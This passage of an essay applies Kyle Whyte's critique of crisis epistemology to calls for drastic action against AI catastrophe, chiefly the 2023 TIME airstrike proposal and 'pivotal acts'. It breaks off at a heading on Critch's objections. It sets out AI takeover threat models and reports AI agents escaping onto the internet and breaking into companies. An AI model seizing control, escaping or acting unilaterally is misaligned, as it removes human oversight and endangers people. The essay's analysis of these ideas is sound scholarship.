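# Calls for drastic or unilateral measures against AI catastrophe, read as crisis epistemology

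## What crisis epistemology is and how a proposal can be tested for it

Crisis epistemology is a term from the philosopher Kyle Whyte, a citizen of the Potawatomi Nation who teaches at the University of Michigan. Epistemology is the study of how people come to know things, and crisis epistemology is a way of knowing the world through a present crisis that people believe is new and urgent, which makes the harm they do in response seem acceptable. Whyte developed the idea from the history of colonialism and applied it mainly to climate policy. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because some writers who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe have proposed drastic ways to prevent it, such as bombing data centers, sabotaging rivals' projects, letting one group act for everybody, and enforcing a treaty on countries that never signed it. These writers describe the danger as new, imminent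 and total. People who took land and flooded villages often described their own emergencies in much the same way, and Whyte's work can help us examine how similar the cases are.

The fear of AI catastrophe rests on a short argument. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train such systems rather than writing in their goals, and nobody can reliably check which goals a system ends up with. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to take control away from people. If it also planned and invented far better than people do, it would probably succeed, and humans might die because they were in the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,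 treat this as the near-certain result of present methods. Most researchers consider it much less likely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer for extinction or something comparably bad was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is better evidence of how widely experts differ than of where the median stands today. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" and that this kind of catastrophe is speculative.

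### The argument

Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, begins with how people excuse colonial violence. They tend to believe that they are responding to a crisis and that a crisis lets them set some moral concerns aside. In the nineteenth century, intensive farming had damaged the soil in parts of Europe and North America. The remedy was guano, and the people who extracted it in South America forced Chinese laborers, among others, to work in terrible conditions. In 1856 Congress passed a law that let Americans seize guano islands outside any other government's lawful jurisdiction. During the same period and afterward, missionaries and teachers broke up Native families in the United States because they thought souls were at stake. The soil damage was real, and whether souls were in danger depends on one's theology, but Whyte's argument covers both cases because the crisis can be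 "real, genuine, or perceived."

Proving that a danger is real is not enough to answer Whyte's critique. Whyte accepts that industrial emissions are destabilizing the climate and has worked on the problem for decades. Another of the essay's examples is the Meriam Report of 1928, which declared an emergency over poverty among Indigenous peoples in the United States. Whyte doesn't dispute the poverty but objects to what followed, when the Bureau of Indian Affairs under John Collier reorganized tribal governments along corporate lines. The new arrangements often weakened older forms of government and tied tribes more closely to extractive industries. Whyte grants that Collier is hard to judge, and that some people see the policy as a gain for self-determination.

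According to Whyte, people treat a bad state of affairs as a crisis because they automatically assume it is imminent. They feel that something horrible is pressing on the present, and that it is so complex or so new that they must go straight to new kinds of solutions. Whyte then looks at how they arrange past, present and future around that feeling. A story is presentist when it arranges time to favor one group's view of the present, and so helps that group gain power or protect its privileges. People who accept such a story stop asking where their own point of view came from. The story rests on two presumptions.

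One feature of crisis epistemology is unprecedentedness, the belief that the past has few usable lessons. This belief makes it easy to forget relevant history. Journalists, scientists and politicians have described the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding American coasts as the first of its kind, although the United States has been moving Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century. Whyte (2019), in *Climate Change*, gives an example from Potawatomi history. The government forced some Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles away, where they had to adjust quickly to a different ecosystem and climate. Anyone who believes that climate displacement is new won't think to ask what those people learned, who moved them, or who ended up with the land.

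The other presumption is urgency. When people believe they must act fast, certain harms come to look "unfortunate, but acceptable." Sometimes they openly admit the sacrifice, and sometimes they never give justice serious attention. Whyte quotes Jonathan Logan of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." In response, Whyte asks where the better environmental future is for a people pushed off its land by a forest conservation project. Whyte thinks both presumptions lend themselves to abuse, even by people who would swear they mean well.

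Whyte (2021), in *Time as Kinship*, adds an explanation of how hurry causes harm, comparing chess played with a clock to chess played without one. Under the clock, a player's attention narrows and they fall back on familiar moves, with no time to ask where those moves came from or whether they are any good. Governments and companies racing to meet a climate deadline similarly fall back on what they already know how to do, including setting up markets and building on Indigenous land without real agreement. These methods preserve the existing state of affairs, which many Indigenous peoples are trying to escape.

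### Celilo Falls and Mount Elgon

Celilo Falls, on the Columbia River between Oregon and Washington, was one of the great fishing places of North America. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council says archaeological evidence suggests that people fished in the area for more than 10,000 years. According to *Celilo Falls*, a history from CRITFC, the fish commission of the river's treaty tribes, as many as 5,000 people would gather there to trade, feast and hold ceremonies. In treaties of 1855, the tribes kept the right to fish at their usual places. Congress authorized The Dalles Dam, a few miles downstream, in 1950. The dam's gates closed on the morning of March 10, 1957, and the falls were under water four and a half hours later.

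The Cold War made the dam seem urgent. Loyola University Chicago's *Debating public benefits* recounts how Herbert West, an executive of a regional waterways association, warned Congress in 1951 of a devastating power shortage in the middle of a struggle with communism. By then the councils of the Yakama, Umatilla, Warm Springs and Nez Perce tribes had passed resolutions against the dam every year since 1945. In 1952 a Yakama delegation also answered the emergency argument on its own terms, telling Congress that many existing dams in the region stood unused and that the money would do more good in the Korean War. These objections made no difference. Whyte quotes a US senator who acknowledged the harm but treated it as a donation to the dam, thanking "our Indian friends" for the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew."

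Government records complicate the story, in a direction that I suspect helps Whyte.

 

Army engineers had chosen The Dalles as a dam site by 1933, well before the Cold War, and noted Celilo only as a "major obstacle to navigation," according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Tribal Circumstances Analysis* (2024). Schick (2024), in *Federal leaders knew Northwest dams would hurt Native communities — and they approved*, describes papers from the 1940s and 1950s in which officials discussed "the Indian problem" and at times counted the end of the tribal fishery among the dam's benefits. The motives for the dam were mostly economic, and the emergency became a useful argument for it only later, so it is hard to believe that fear of the Soviet Union made decent people overlook the harm. Whyte's claim that crisis talk masks power fits this history better than panic does. A test for crisis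 epistemology must therefore examine more than whether people sincerely felt rushed.

Congress approved the dam over the four tribes' objections before they signed settlements for the flooding of their fishing sites. The settlements were worth about $26.9 million in all by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's figures, and the tribes kept their treaty right to fish. Fitzgerald reported JoDe Goudy, the Yakama Nation's chairman, as saying that the native nations along the river never consented to the dams. A payment that people negotiate after losing the argument compensates them for the decision but doesn't amount to consent.

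Whyte's other main case concerns a response to climate change, and its causes are more complicated than the essay's short account suggests. In the 1990s the FACE Foundation of the Netherlands and the Uganda Wildlife Authority started a plantation in Mount Elgon National Park, in eastern Uganda, to offset carbon emissions from Dutch energy utilities. Whyte quotes Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who wrote in 2008 that the wildlife authority violently drove out the Benet, the mountain's Indigenous people, after Uganda declared the park in 1993. By their account, families moved into caves and mosques, park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004, and villagers could no longer graze animals or gather food in the forest.

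Other accounts differ on the deaths and on the cause. Lang and Byakola's *A funny place to store carbon* (2006), though fiercely critical of the project, describes violence on both sides and "several people" killed. Global Issues' *Mount Elgon Eviction Has Reduced Us to Beggars* (2009) notes that the FACE Foundation denied any connection between its trees and the eviction of the Benet. According to Amnesty International, the evictions date back to 1983, a decade before the planting, when the stated reason was conservation. So it would be wrong to say that climate urgency caused the evictions.

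The narrower claim that the carbon project gave outsiders a stake in keeping people off the land does hold up. Faris reported in *Fortune* that the wildlife authority evicted another 300 families in 2002. WRM's *Uganda FACE Foundation carbon conflict and FSC certification* quotes SGS, the company that assessed the forest for a certificate of good management. SGS acknowledged that the project could not continue without further evictions and advised that "more speed may be required to ensure the evictions are carried out successfully." Mejje Christopher, a former parish chief living as a squatter in the lowlands, told Global Issues about the evictions: "Transferring us means burying us, completely."

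Whyte also mentions the Site C dam in British Columbia. In Whyte's account, its planners violated Indigenous rights and treaties for the sake of clean energy, and its electricity will crowd out renewable projects that some First Nations were building themselves.

Whyte selected these cases and doesn't count the emergencies that governments handled without wronging anyone, so readers can't use the essay to estimate how often belief in a crisis leads to harm. Whyte calls the essay's ideas "speculations" that may be relevant to other crises. It seems fair to use them as a list of things to be suspicious of, and then to judge each proposal on its own evidence.

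### Coordination, and how long it takes

Whyte's alternative is an epistemology of coordination, which means judging a situation, and any response to it, by the state of kinship among the people affected. Whyte uses "kinship" to mean moral bonds of mutual responsibility, such as care, consent and reciprocity, which can exist between a mentor and a student, between nations, or between people and animals. A group with strong bonds can respond to a shock together, while a group without them will respond in ways that hurt some of its members.

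One of Whyte's examples comes from the mid-twentieth century, when the United States relocated many Native families to large cities. Some households, which the anthropologist Susan Lobo associates with "urban clan mothers," gave newcomers food, housing, healing and a link back to their homelands. Whyte says relocation was an actual crisis for the people relocated. They got through it by extending kinship to people outside their own tribes.

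International law has tried to define consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets out a standard of free, prior and informed consent, under which peoples should agree to a project before it affects them, without pressure and knowing what it involves. In *Time as Kinship*, Whyte applies the standard to Mareña Renovables, a wind farm that developers planned for the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico to prevent 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some of the Indigenous people there resisted, citing the desecration of their land, threats against those who raised concerns, and the lack of respectful consultation. The project ended in 2018, largely because its backers had not respected the right to consent. Isabel Altamirano-Jiménez, whose study of the region Whyte draws on, found that Indigenous farmers did not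 object to wind power itself but wanted a share of the benefits and a collective say.

All of this takes time, and Whyte (2020), in *Too late for indigenous climate justice*, argues that the world has already crossed a "relational tipping point." Trust, consent and accountability between Indigenous peoples and other societies are so damaged that repairing them may take too long to avert some of the dangers of climate change. Whyte adds that people in the Indigenous climate justice movement agree resolutely on the need for urgent action. Even so, people who think in terms of coordination do not sacrifice relationships for speed, though this position is harder to hold when the danger would kill everyone in the relationship.

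More recently, Whyte has questioned whether there is a trade-off at all. In Overthink's *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte*, a podcast interview that came after the UN climate conference of November 2025, Whyte argued that consent is in many ways the faster route. Companies and governments rush out forest-carbon schemes that few people trust and that provoke an uproar. The Yurok Tribe, by contrast, moved carefully, got the support of its own community and its neighbors, and won back forest that protects salmon and stores carbon.

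Mareña Renovables fits that claim well, but the Dalles Dam doesn't. The dam went from authorization to a full reservoir in seven years, over the tribes' objections, and it still generates power. Bypassing people is slow when they can stop you, but it can be very quick when they can't, and those cases ought to worry us most.

### Five questions to ask of a proposal

The five questions below are based on points from Whyte's essays, but Whyte gives no checklist, and the wording and order are this reference's own. They don't add up to a score. The questions about harm and consent deserve the most weight, because an advocate can exaggerate the novelty of a danger and still propose something quite harmless. Even a bad result on all five doesn't mean the danger is imaginary, since Whyte's critique applies to real crises too.

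1. *Do the advocates say that the danger has no usable precedent?* Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence, so part of this claim is simply true. The warning sign is an advocate who uses the novelty to set aside things people do know about, such as how earlier arms agreements held up, or what happened when governments used force to stop a weapon from being built.

2. *Does urgency excuse harm?* Being in a hurry is no fault, and Whyte wants urgent action as well. The thing to look for is a passage where the author names a harm and lets the deadline settle the matter, as the senator did at Celilo. Silence counts too, if an obvious harm follows from the plan and the author never brings it up.

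3. *Who bears the harm, and did they consent?* Free, prior and informed consent is the yardstick here, even where the people at risk are not Indigenous. Compensation after the decision doesn't meet it. A government's signature may not meet it either: Uganda's wildlife authority agreed to the trees on Mount Elgon, and the Benet did not.

4. *Whose present order does the proposal save, and does it hide anyone's power?* A plan to save humanity can also leave the same few states and companies in charge. Celilo suggests a practical way to check, which is to find out who wanted the measure before the emergency came along, and who would go on wanting it if the emergency passed.

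5. *Does the response build relationships or break them?* This covers how people reach the decision as well as what it leaves behind. Strict rules can build trust if the weaker parties help to write them and can check that the stronger ones comply. A measure can also do both at once, drawing its members closer together while it threatens everyone outside.

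## The 2023 TIME op-ed and the airstrike on a rogue data center

The best-known proposal to stop AI by force appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023, in an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An open letter that month had asked AI labs to pause for at least six months from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had also released in March. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that learning to make a superintelligence safe could easily take half that long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, he argued, but nobody would survive that failure.

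### The proposal, clause by clause

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt AI that is trained only on problems in biology and never learns to talk or plan, but he was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Operators would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train the most powerful systems. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips.

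The op-ed calls for tracking every GPU sold and for international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. It became famous for its clause on countries that stay out of those agreements. If intelligence showed such a country building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Their diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the nuclear-armed members would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

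The op-ed's harshest clauses follow from its premise that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people on every continent. Closing one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air whatever other countries do, while a ban that covers all but one country may achieve only delay. Yudkowsky later argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that if large data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the system that killed everyone. Anyone who accepts this has to decide what to do about a country that refuses to join the ban.

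### What the addenda ruled out

The op-ed soon came up at a White House press briefing, as a reader noted under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that kept researching the technology. On March 31 he explained that he meant a conventional strike, and that the nuclear risk was that the other side might respond with nuclear weapons. He thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense.

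He had spoken less carefully on an earlier podcast. While trying to picture a world with a working ban, he described a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. In 2026, readers brought up the remark and his retraction in the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He had explained that he was imagining a world where the ban was already in place, not endorsing a policy for reaching it, and said, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing."

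Vice also made the better objection that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, was a fear about the future, and that no great power would tolerate a foreign airstrike on, for instance, a data center in San Antonio. In Yudkowsky's example, however, the United States, Britain and China are on the same side and Russia is the holdout. Those three countries strike only after they have all come to believe that large training runs might kill their own populations. This answers the charge that he wanted Washington and Beijing to bomb each other. It also limits the proposal to a world in which the two countries leading the AI race have already agreed to stop, and the op-ed has little on how to reach that agreement beyond convincing leaders that their own children are in danger.

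Yudkowsky didn't expect it to happen. "I expect that we all die," he wrote in the same addendum. He defended the airstrike clause by arguing that a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily was impossible, while a coalition of nuclear powers enforcing a ban on the rest would be extraordinary but possible.

In the addendum, Yudkowsky argued that the allies should announce the threat well in advance, even if large GPU clusters were harmless, because wars start when one government misjudges what another believes and will do. This is sensible advice on deterrence, but it should worry even readers who share his fears, because a country could lose its data center, and the people inside, to a mistaken belief. The op-ed gives that country no way to contest the evidence.

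### Lawful force and the Osirak precedent

Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. In his March 30 addendum, he replied that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and an effective treaty may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. But most people use the word "violence" only for force outside the law, and he thought the distinction important. For example, he opposed restrictive zoning rules but would not endorse shooting a city councilor who enforced them.

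Three years later, somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "no data centers." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes that shooting and reports that within days, according to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack on Altman's home revived the argument about the op-ed. In the recorded debate *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped create the moment. The host, Liron Shapira, completely disagreed.

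*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from that April, is Yudkowsky's long reply. He writes that force in a well-run state is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." People know they can pay their taxes and not get shot. He argues that a private attack has none of these qualities and wouldn't work either. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, somebody would replace him, and if an AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. One reader was uneasy that Yudkowsky called terrorism ineffective when the obvious thing to say is that it is wrong, but noted that he had also rejected the idea that it would be fine if it worked.

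This is an adequate response to the claim that the op-ed licenses private attacks, but a weaker defense of the airstrike. A state that has not joined the agreement never accepted the law it would be breaking. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

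A commenter on the forum's copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* approved of Israel's raid on Osirak but objected that it was unlawful and that no treaty had sanctioned it. The UN Security Council had condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not, so a country outside the treaty bombed a member, which is nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky proposed. Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret and on a larger scale, and historians still argue over whether the raid set the program back or gave it its real start. Osirak is decent evidence that a country can destroy a facility on its own judgment and get away with it, but it does little to show that such a strike would be lawful or that its effects would last.

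The strike could also harm people who have no way to avoid it, whereas under domestic law the person who breaks the law is usually the one who goes to jail. In his 2026 example, North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China tell it to shut the data center down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. The government in Pyongyang can predict the strike and avoid it, but the technicians and guards can't, and neither can people in Seoul if North Korea retaliates.

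### Who pays the price that the op-ed admits

Yudkowsky defends his blunt wording by saying he was honest about the harm his proposal could cause. He cited George Orwell, who thought that vague language wins support for brutal policies because nobody has to justify the harm they do. The defense has some merit, because an advocate who calls for a binding treaty without mentioning enforcement leaves out the part that readers most need to judge. Yudkowsky included it and invited readers to argue that the harm he would accept was too great.

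This kind of honesty doesn't answer the charge of crisis epistemology, however. The senator Whyte quotes on Celilo Falls was open about the sacrifice, but other people had to make it.

The op-ed also describes the harm its policy could cause less fully than its author supposed. He named the airstrike, the shooting war and the risk of a nuclear exchange, but he didn't write how many people would die in that exchange or where they live. The only child he named is Nina, whose first lost tooth his partner had told him about in an email. She might get to grow up if governments adopted the policy, but he named nobody who might die because of it.

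In other respects the proposal looks very different from the dam at Celilo. The enforcing countries must first give up the technology themselves, for their armies as well as their companies, and the United States would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky also named the people and companies he held responsible, writing that OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, that DeepMind had no plan at all, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was gloating about having made Google "dance." His proposal would begin by shutting down the leading projects of the richest companies in his own country, so he was probably not using an emergency to protect the powerful.

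However, the plan would leave the nuclear order as it is. The enforcers are "allied nuclear countries," and a country without a nuclear deterrent would have very little bargaining power against them. A poor country that wanted a big cluster for medical research would face the same airstrike as a dictator, because the exception for biology was the first thing Yudkowsky offered to give up. The airstrike fails the standard of free, prior and informed consent because it is meant for countries that refuse.

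As with the dam, some people want attacks on data centers for reasons unrelated to the emergency. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that a third commercial data center, in Bahrain, was also hit. A treaty that made such strikes respectable would give governments at war a new excuse for them, so its members would need a way to tell a real violation from a pretext. The op-ed relies on "intelligence" for this, the kind of evidence that outsiders find hardest to check.

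### The arithmetic of nuclear risk

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the nuclear risk he would accept, but one can work out what he would need to believe.

The usual estimate of the worst case in a nuclear war comes from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains that soot from burning cities would spread around the planet and block sunlight, causing crops to fail worldwide. The researchers modeled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They then estimated how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that people had eaten their stores and international food trade had stopped. In the largest war they modeled, between Russia and the United States with its allies, 4,400 warheads kill about 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion starve.

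The famine would be worst in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Food supplies would fall by about 99 percent in the United States, Russia and China, and by roughly 90 percent or more in Britain. India, which no warhead hits in this scenario, would still lose about two thirds of its food. Many countries in Africa and the Middle East would suffer badly from the end of trade, while Australia and New Zealand would fare best and would probably receive refugees. The seven countries under attack had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year the study used for its population figures. Even if all of them died, at least 3 billion of the dead would be in countries that nobody had attacked.

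Scientists dispute how bad a nuclear winter would be. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, another team of modelers expects less soot and less severe outcomes. The review treats nuclear war as unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

Suppose the war would kill 5 billion people and the airstrike policy makes it one percentage point more likely. The policy then adds 50 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. The policy therefore prevents as many expected deaths as it adds if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points (50/83) for every point it adds to the risk of nuclear war. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after such a disaster, cites two models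 that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, so one extra point is roughly equal to another year of the existing risk.

The same sum works for other estimates. Let *n* be the added chance of nuclear war, *e* the chance of extinction by AI without the policy, and *s* the share of that chance which the policy removes. The policy saves more lives than it costs when

*s* × *e* > 0.6 × *n*

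The table gives the smallest share that the policy would have to remove.

| Chance of extinction by AI without the policy | Share to remove if nuclear risk rises by 1 point | Share to remove if nuclear risk rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | impossible |
| 5% | 12% | impossible |
| 10% | 6% | 60% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 99.5% | 0.6% | 6% |

People who know the field fall on very different rows of the table. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists: a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years, as a reasonable number to give governments, and a personal view, from April 2024, that the existential threat was above 50 percent. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou's review of the 2025 book, gives Yudkowsky's own figure as 99.5 percent. On that row, the policy passes almost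 any test. Konstantinou worries that a belief this strong "might justify almost anything," including total surveillance, and the table supports that worry as far as nuclear risk is concerned.

The share of the risk that a strike removes is the hardest number to estimate. A government can rebuild a bombed data center or hide the next one. Konstantinou points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that much more efficient AI is possible and that a dangerous system might someday fit into a building too small to notice. If a strike delays the danger by only a year or two, it removes little of the risk unless somebody uses that time to solve the problem. The members could also try sanctions or cut off the supply of chips, so the estimate should count only what a strike adds to those measures. But a threat that everybody believes might keep many data centers from being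 built, and the policy would then have a much larger effect than any single strike.

The break-even figure also depends on how many people the war would kill. Xia's team assumed a world population of 6.7 billion. If the same share of today's population died, the toll would be about 6.6 billion, which raises the break-even figure from 0.6 to 0.8. If only the bombs killed people, with no nuclear winter, it would drop to about 0.04. A war with North Korea would probably involve far fewer warheads than one with Russia. In the study's smallest scenario, with 100 small weapons, about 255 million people starve, and the break-even figure is around 0.03.

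So the case for a strike gets easier to make as the target gets weaker. Bombing a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally adds almost nothing to the risk of nuclear war, so even a tiny reduction in the danger from AI would seem to justify it. Someone who weighed only these two risks would hesitate to bomb Russia but not most other countries. This is the clearest form of the pattern Whyte describes, because the deaths of people who can't retaliate become the easiest to accept.

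Another commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* saw the proposal as a reason to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, which endorses drastic acts only because a rough sum of benefits and harms favors them. A count of expected deaths does leave out consent. The figure of 50 million represents billions of people who would each face a small extra chance of starving, and nobody asked them. But leaving the data center alone would expose the same people to a different danger, also without their consent. The lack of consent counts against both the airstrike and the companies building the technology, so it can't settle the matter without some view of how large the danger is.

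### Future people and Torres's objection

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the op-ed in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, arguing that Yudkowsky finds the risk of nuclear war acceptable because of his hopes for the far future. On Torres's account, Yudkowsky's reasoning is that survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild and eventually settle space, whereas a hostile AI would leave no survivors. Torres quoted Yudkowsky's reply to a question on Twitter about how many people could die to prevent such an AI. Yudkowsky wrote that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population," with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

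Counting future people greatly changes the result. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 times as many people will live in the future as are alive now. Extinction then means losing about 838 billion lives, while a nuclear war from which civilization recovers still kills 5 billion, so the break-even figure falls from 0.6 to 0.006. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 digital people might one day live in computer simulations. If that many lives are at stake, 5 billion deaths are too few to affect the answer, and so are the deaths from any other atrocity that leaves enough survivors for civilization to recover.

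The future can also count against risking nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a hundred led to extinction because the survivors never recovered, the break-even figure in the first example would rise from 0.006 to about 0.016. That is still far below 0.6, so Torres is right that this way of counting makes terrible things look easy to justify.

But Torres goes too far in treating the far future as the reason for the proposal. The figure of 0.6 counts only people alive today, and the op-ed appeals to children already born. Someone who doesn't care about space colonies but thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone could accept the airstrike clause for the sake of the living. The more serious disagreement is about the 50 percent estimate. Torres sees no plausible account of how an AI could kill everybody, and thinks that appealing to inventions beyond human understanding makes the discussion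 empty. Torres also rejects multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, because the same method could make you afraid to sneeze if someone told you that sneezing might blow up the universe.

Readers who put the chance of extinction near zero will not get as far as considering the airstrike. But part of the case for that estimate has weakened since 2023, when Vice called the most advanced systems "stochastic parrots," programs that string words together with no mind behind them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by September 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and that AI agents at OpenAI had got loose onto the internet and by July were breaking into other companies. These events don't show that an AI could kill everyone, but they make an estimate of zero harder to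 defend.

### Yudkowsky's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has kept to the central demand. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize." The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* interprets this remark as leaving no middle ground. In the book, he and Soares accept the risk of war with a nuclear state "because data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons," a line that Konstantinou quotes.

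Some of the terms had changed by April 2026. Instead of shutting down every large cluster, governments would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision, in line with a draft treaty from MIRI. A missile strike would be for "the last extremity of failed diplomacy." Yudkowsky says TIME gave him one day to write the original op-ed so that it would be topical. He still stands by the sentence about the airstrike, and accuses people of making up quotes when they shorten it to a call for bombing data centers.

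Yudkowsky also relies more on history than he did, even though he, Bensinger and their co-authors expect "an unprecedented catastrophe." He writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still cooperated to slow the spread. One commenter answered that this cooperation came after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and asked whether a ban on AI would also need a catastrophe first.

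The comparison also raises a problem for the airstrike clause. Most countries without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-armed states to pursue disarmament. Under the 2023 op-ed's proposal, a country outside the agreement would gain nothing by joining except its own survival, and only a government that already believed in the danger would see that as a benefit.

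## Pivotal acts: one group stopping everyone else

A pivotal act is an action by one group, usually with the help of a powerful AI, that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. The idea is older than the airstrike in the TIME op-ed and, unlike the airstrike, doesn't depend on a coalition of governments that have already agreed to stop.

The term originally had a wider meaning. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website about AI safety ideas, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Some of the entry's examples don't involve attacking anyone, such as making people far more intelligent, or running simulated copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed to give them time to work out how to make AI safe. A measure that raised the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable, but too small to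 count as pivotal.

### The argument for acting without agreement

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is needed because the ability to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would spread. He expects that two years after the leading developer has an AGI capable of destroying the world, five others will have one too, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Weaker and weaker groups would then follow. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would gain some time, but somebody less careful would eventually build one unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building an AI too weak to hurt anyone wouldn't help either, because the next developer could still build a stronger one.

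If any careless developer can end the world, and developers fail to reach an agreement, someone must act without one. Whoever first controls an AGI has a short time to do it.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs. He writes that he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. All the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will consider, and he chose an example he could disown. This makes the argument hard to judge, because readers are told that some drastic act is necessary but not which one, so they can't work out whom it would hurt.

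Yudkowsky also stresses a difficulty in his own argument. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else, so any AI that could carry out a pivotal act could also kill everybody if its makers had got its goals wrong. The group would have to trust it on the first attempt. Near the start of the essay, he writes that if somebody could get an AGI to do a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it." He meant that he was asking for very little, and he thought researchers were not on course to deliver even that. But a 49 percent chance of a billion deaths comes to 490 million expected deaths, a risk worth accepting only if everyone would otherwise die. He doesn't say who would be entitled to accept it.

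In an online exchange about pivotal acts, one reader expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as the team acted. Yudkowsky had no real answer to this. He couldn't see the owners of any leading lab, or their governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis forming a closed-off team at DeepMind, or making an emergency pact with Singapore. He also granted that an AI able to destroy chips worldwide could probably destroy other things, or threaten to.

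### Critch's objections and the replies

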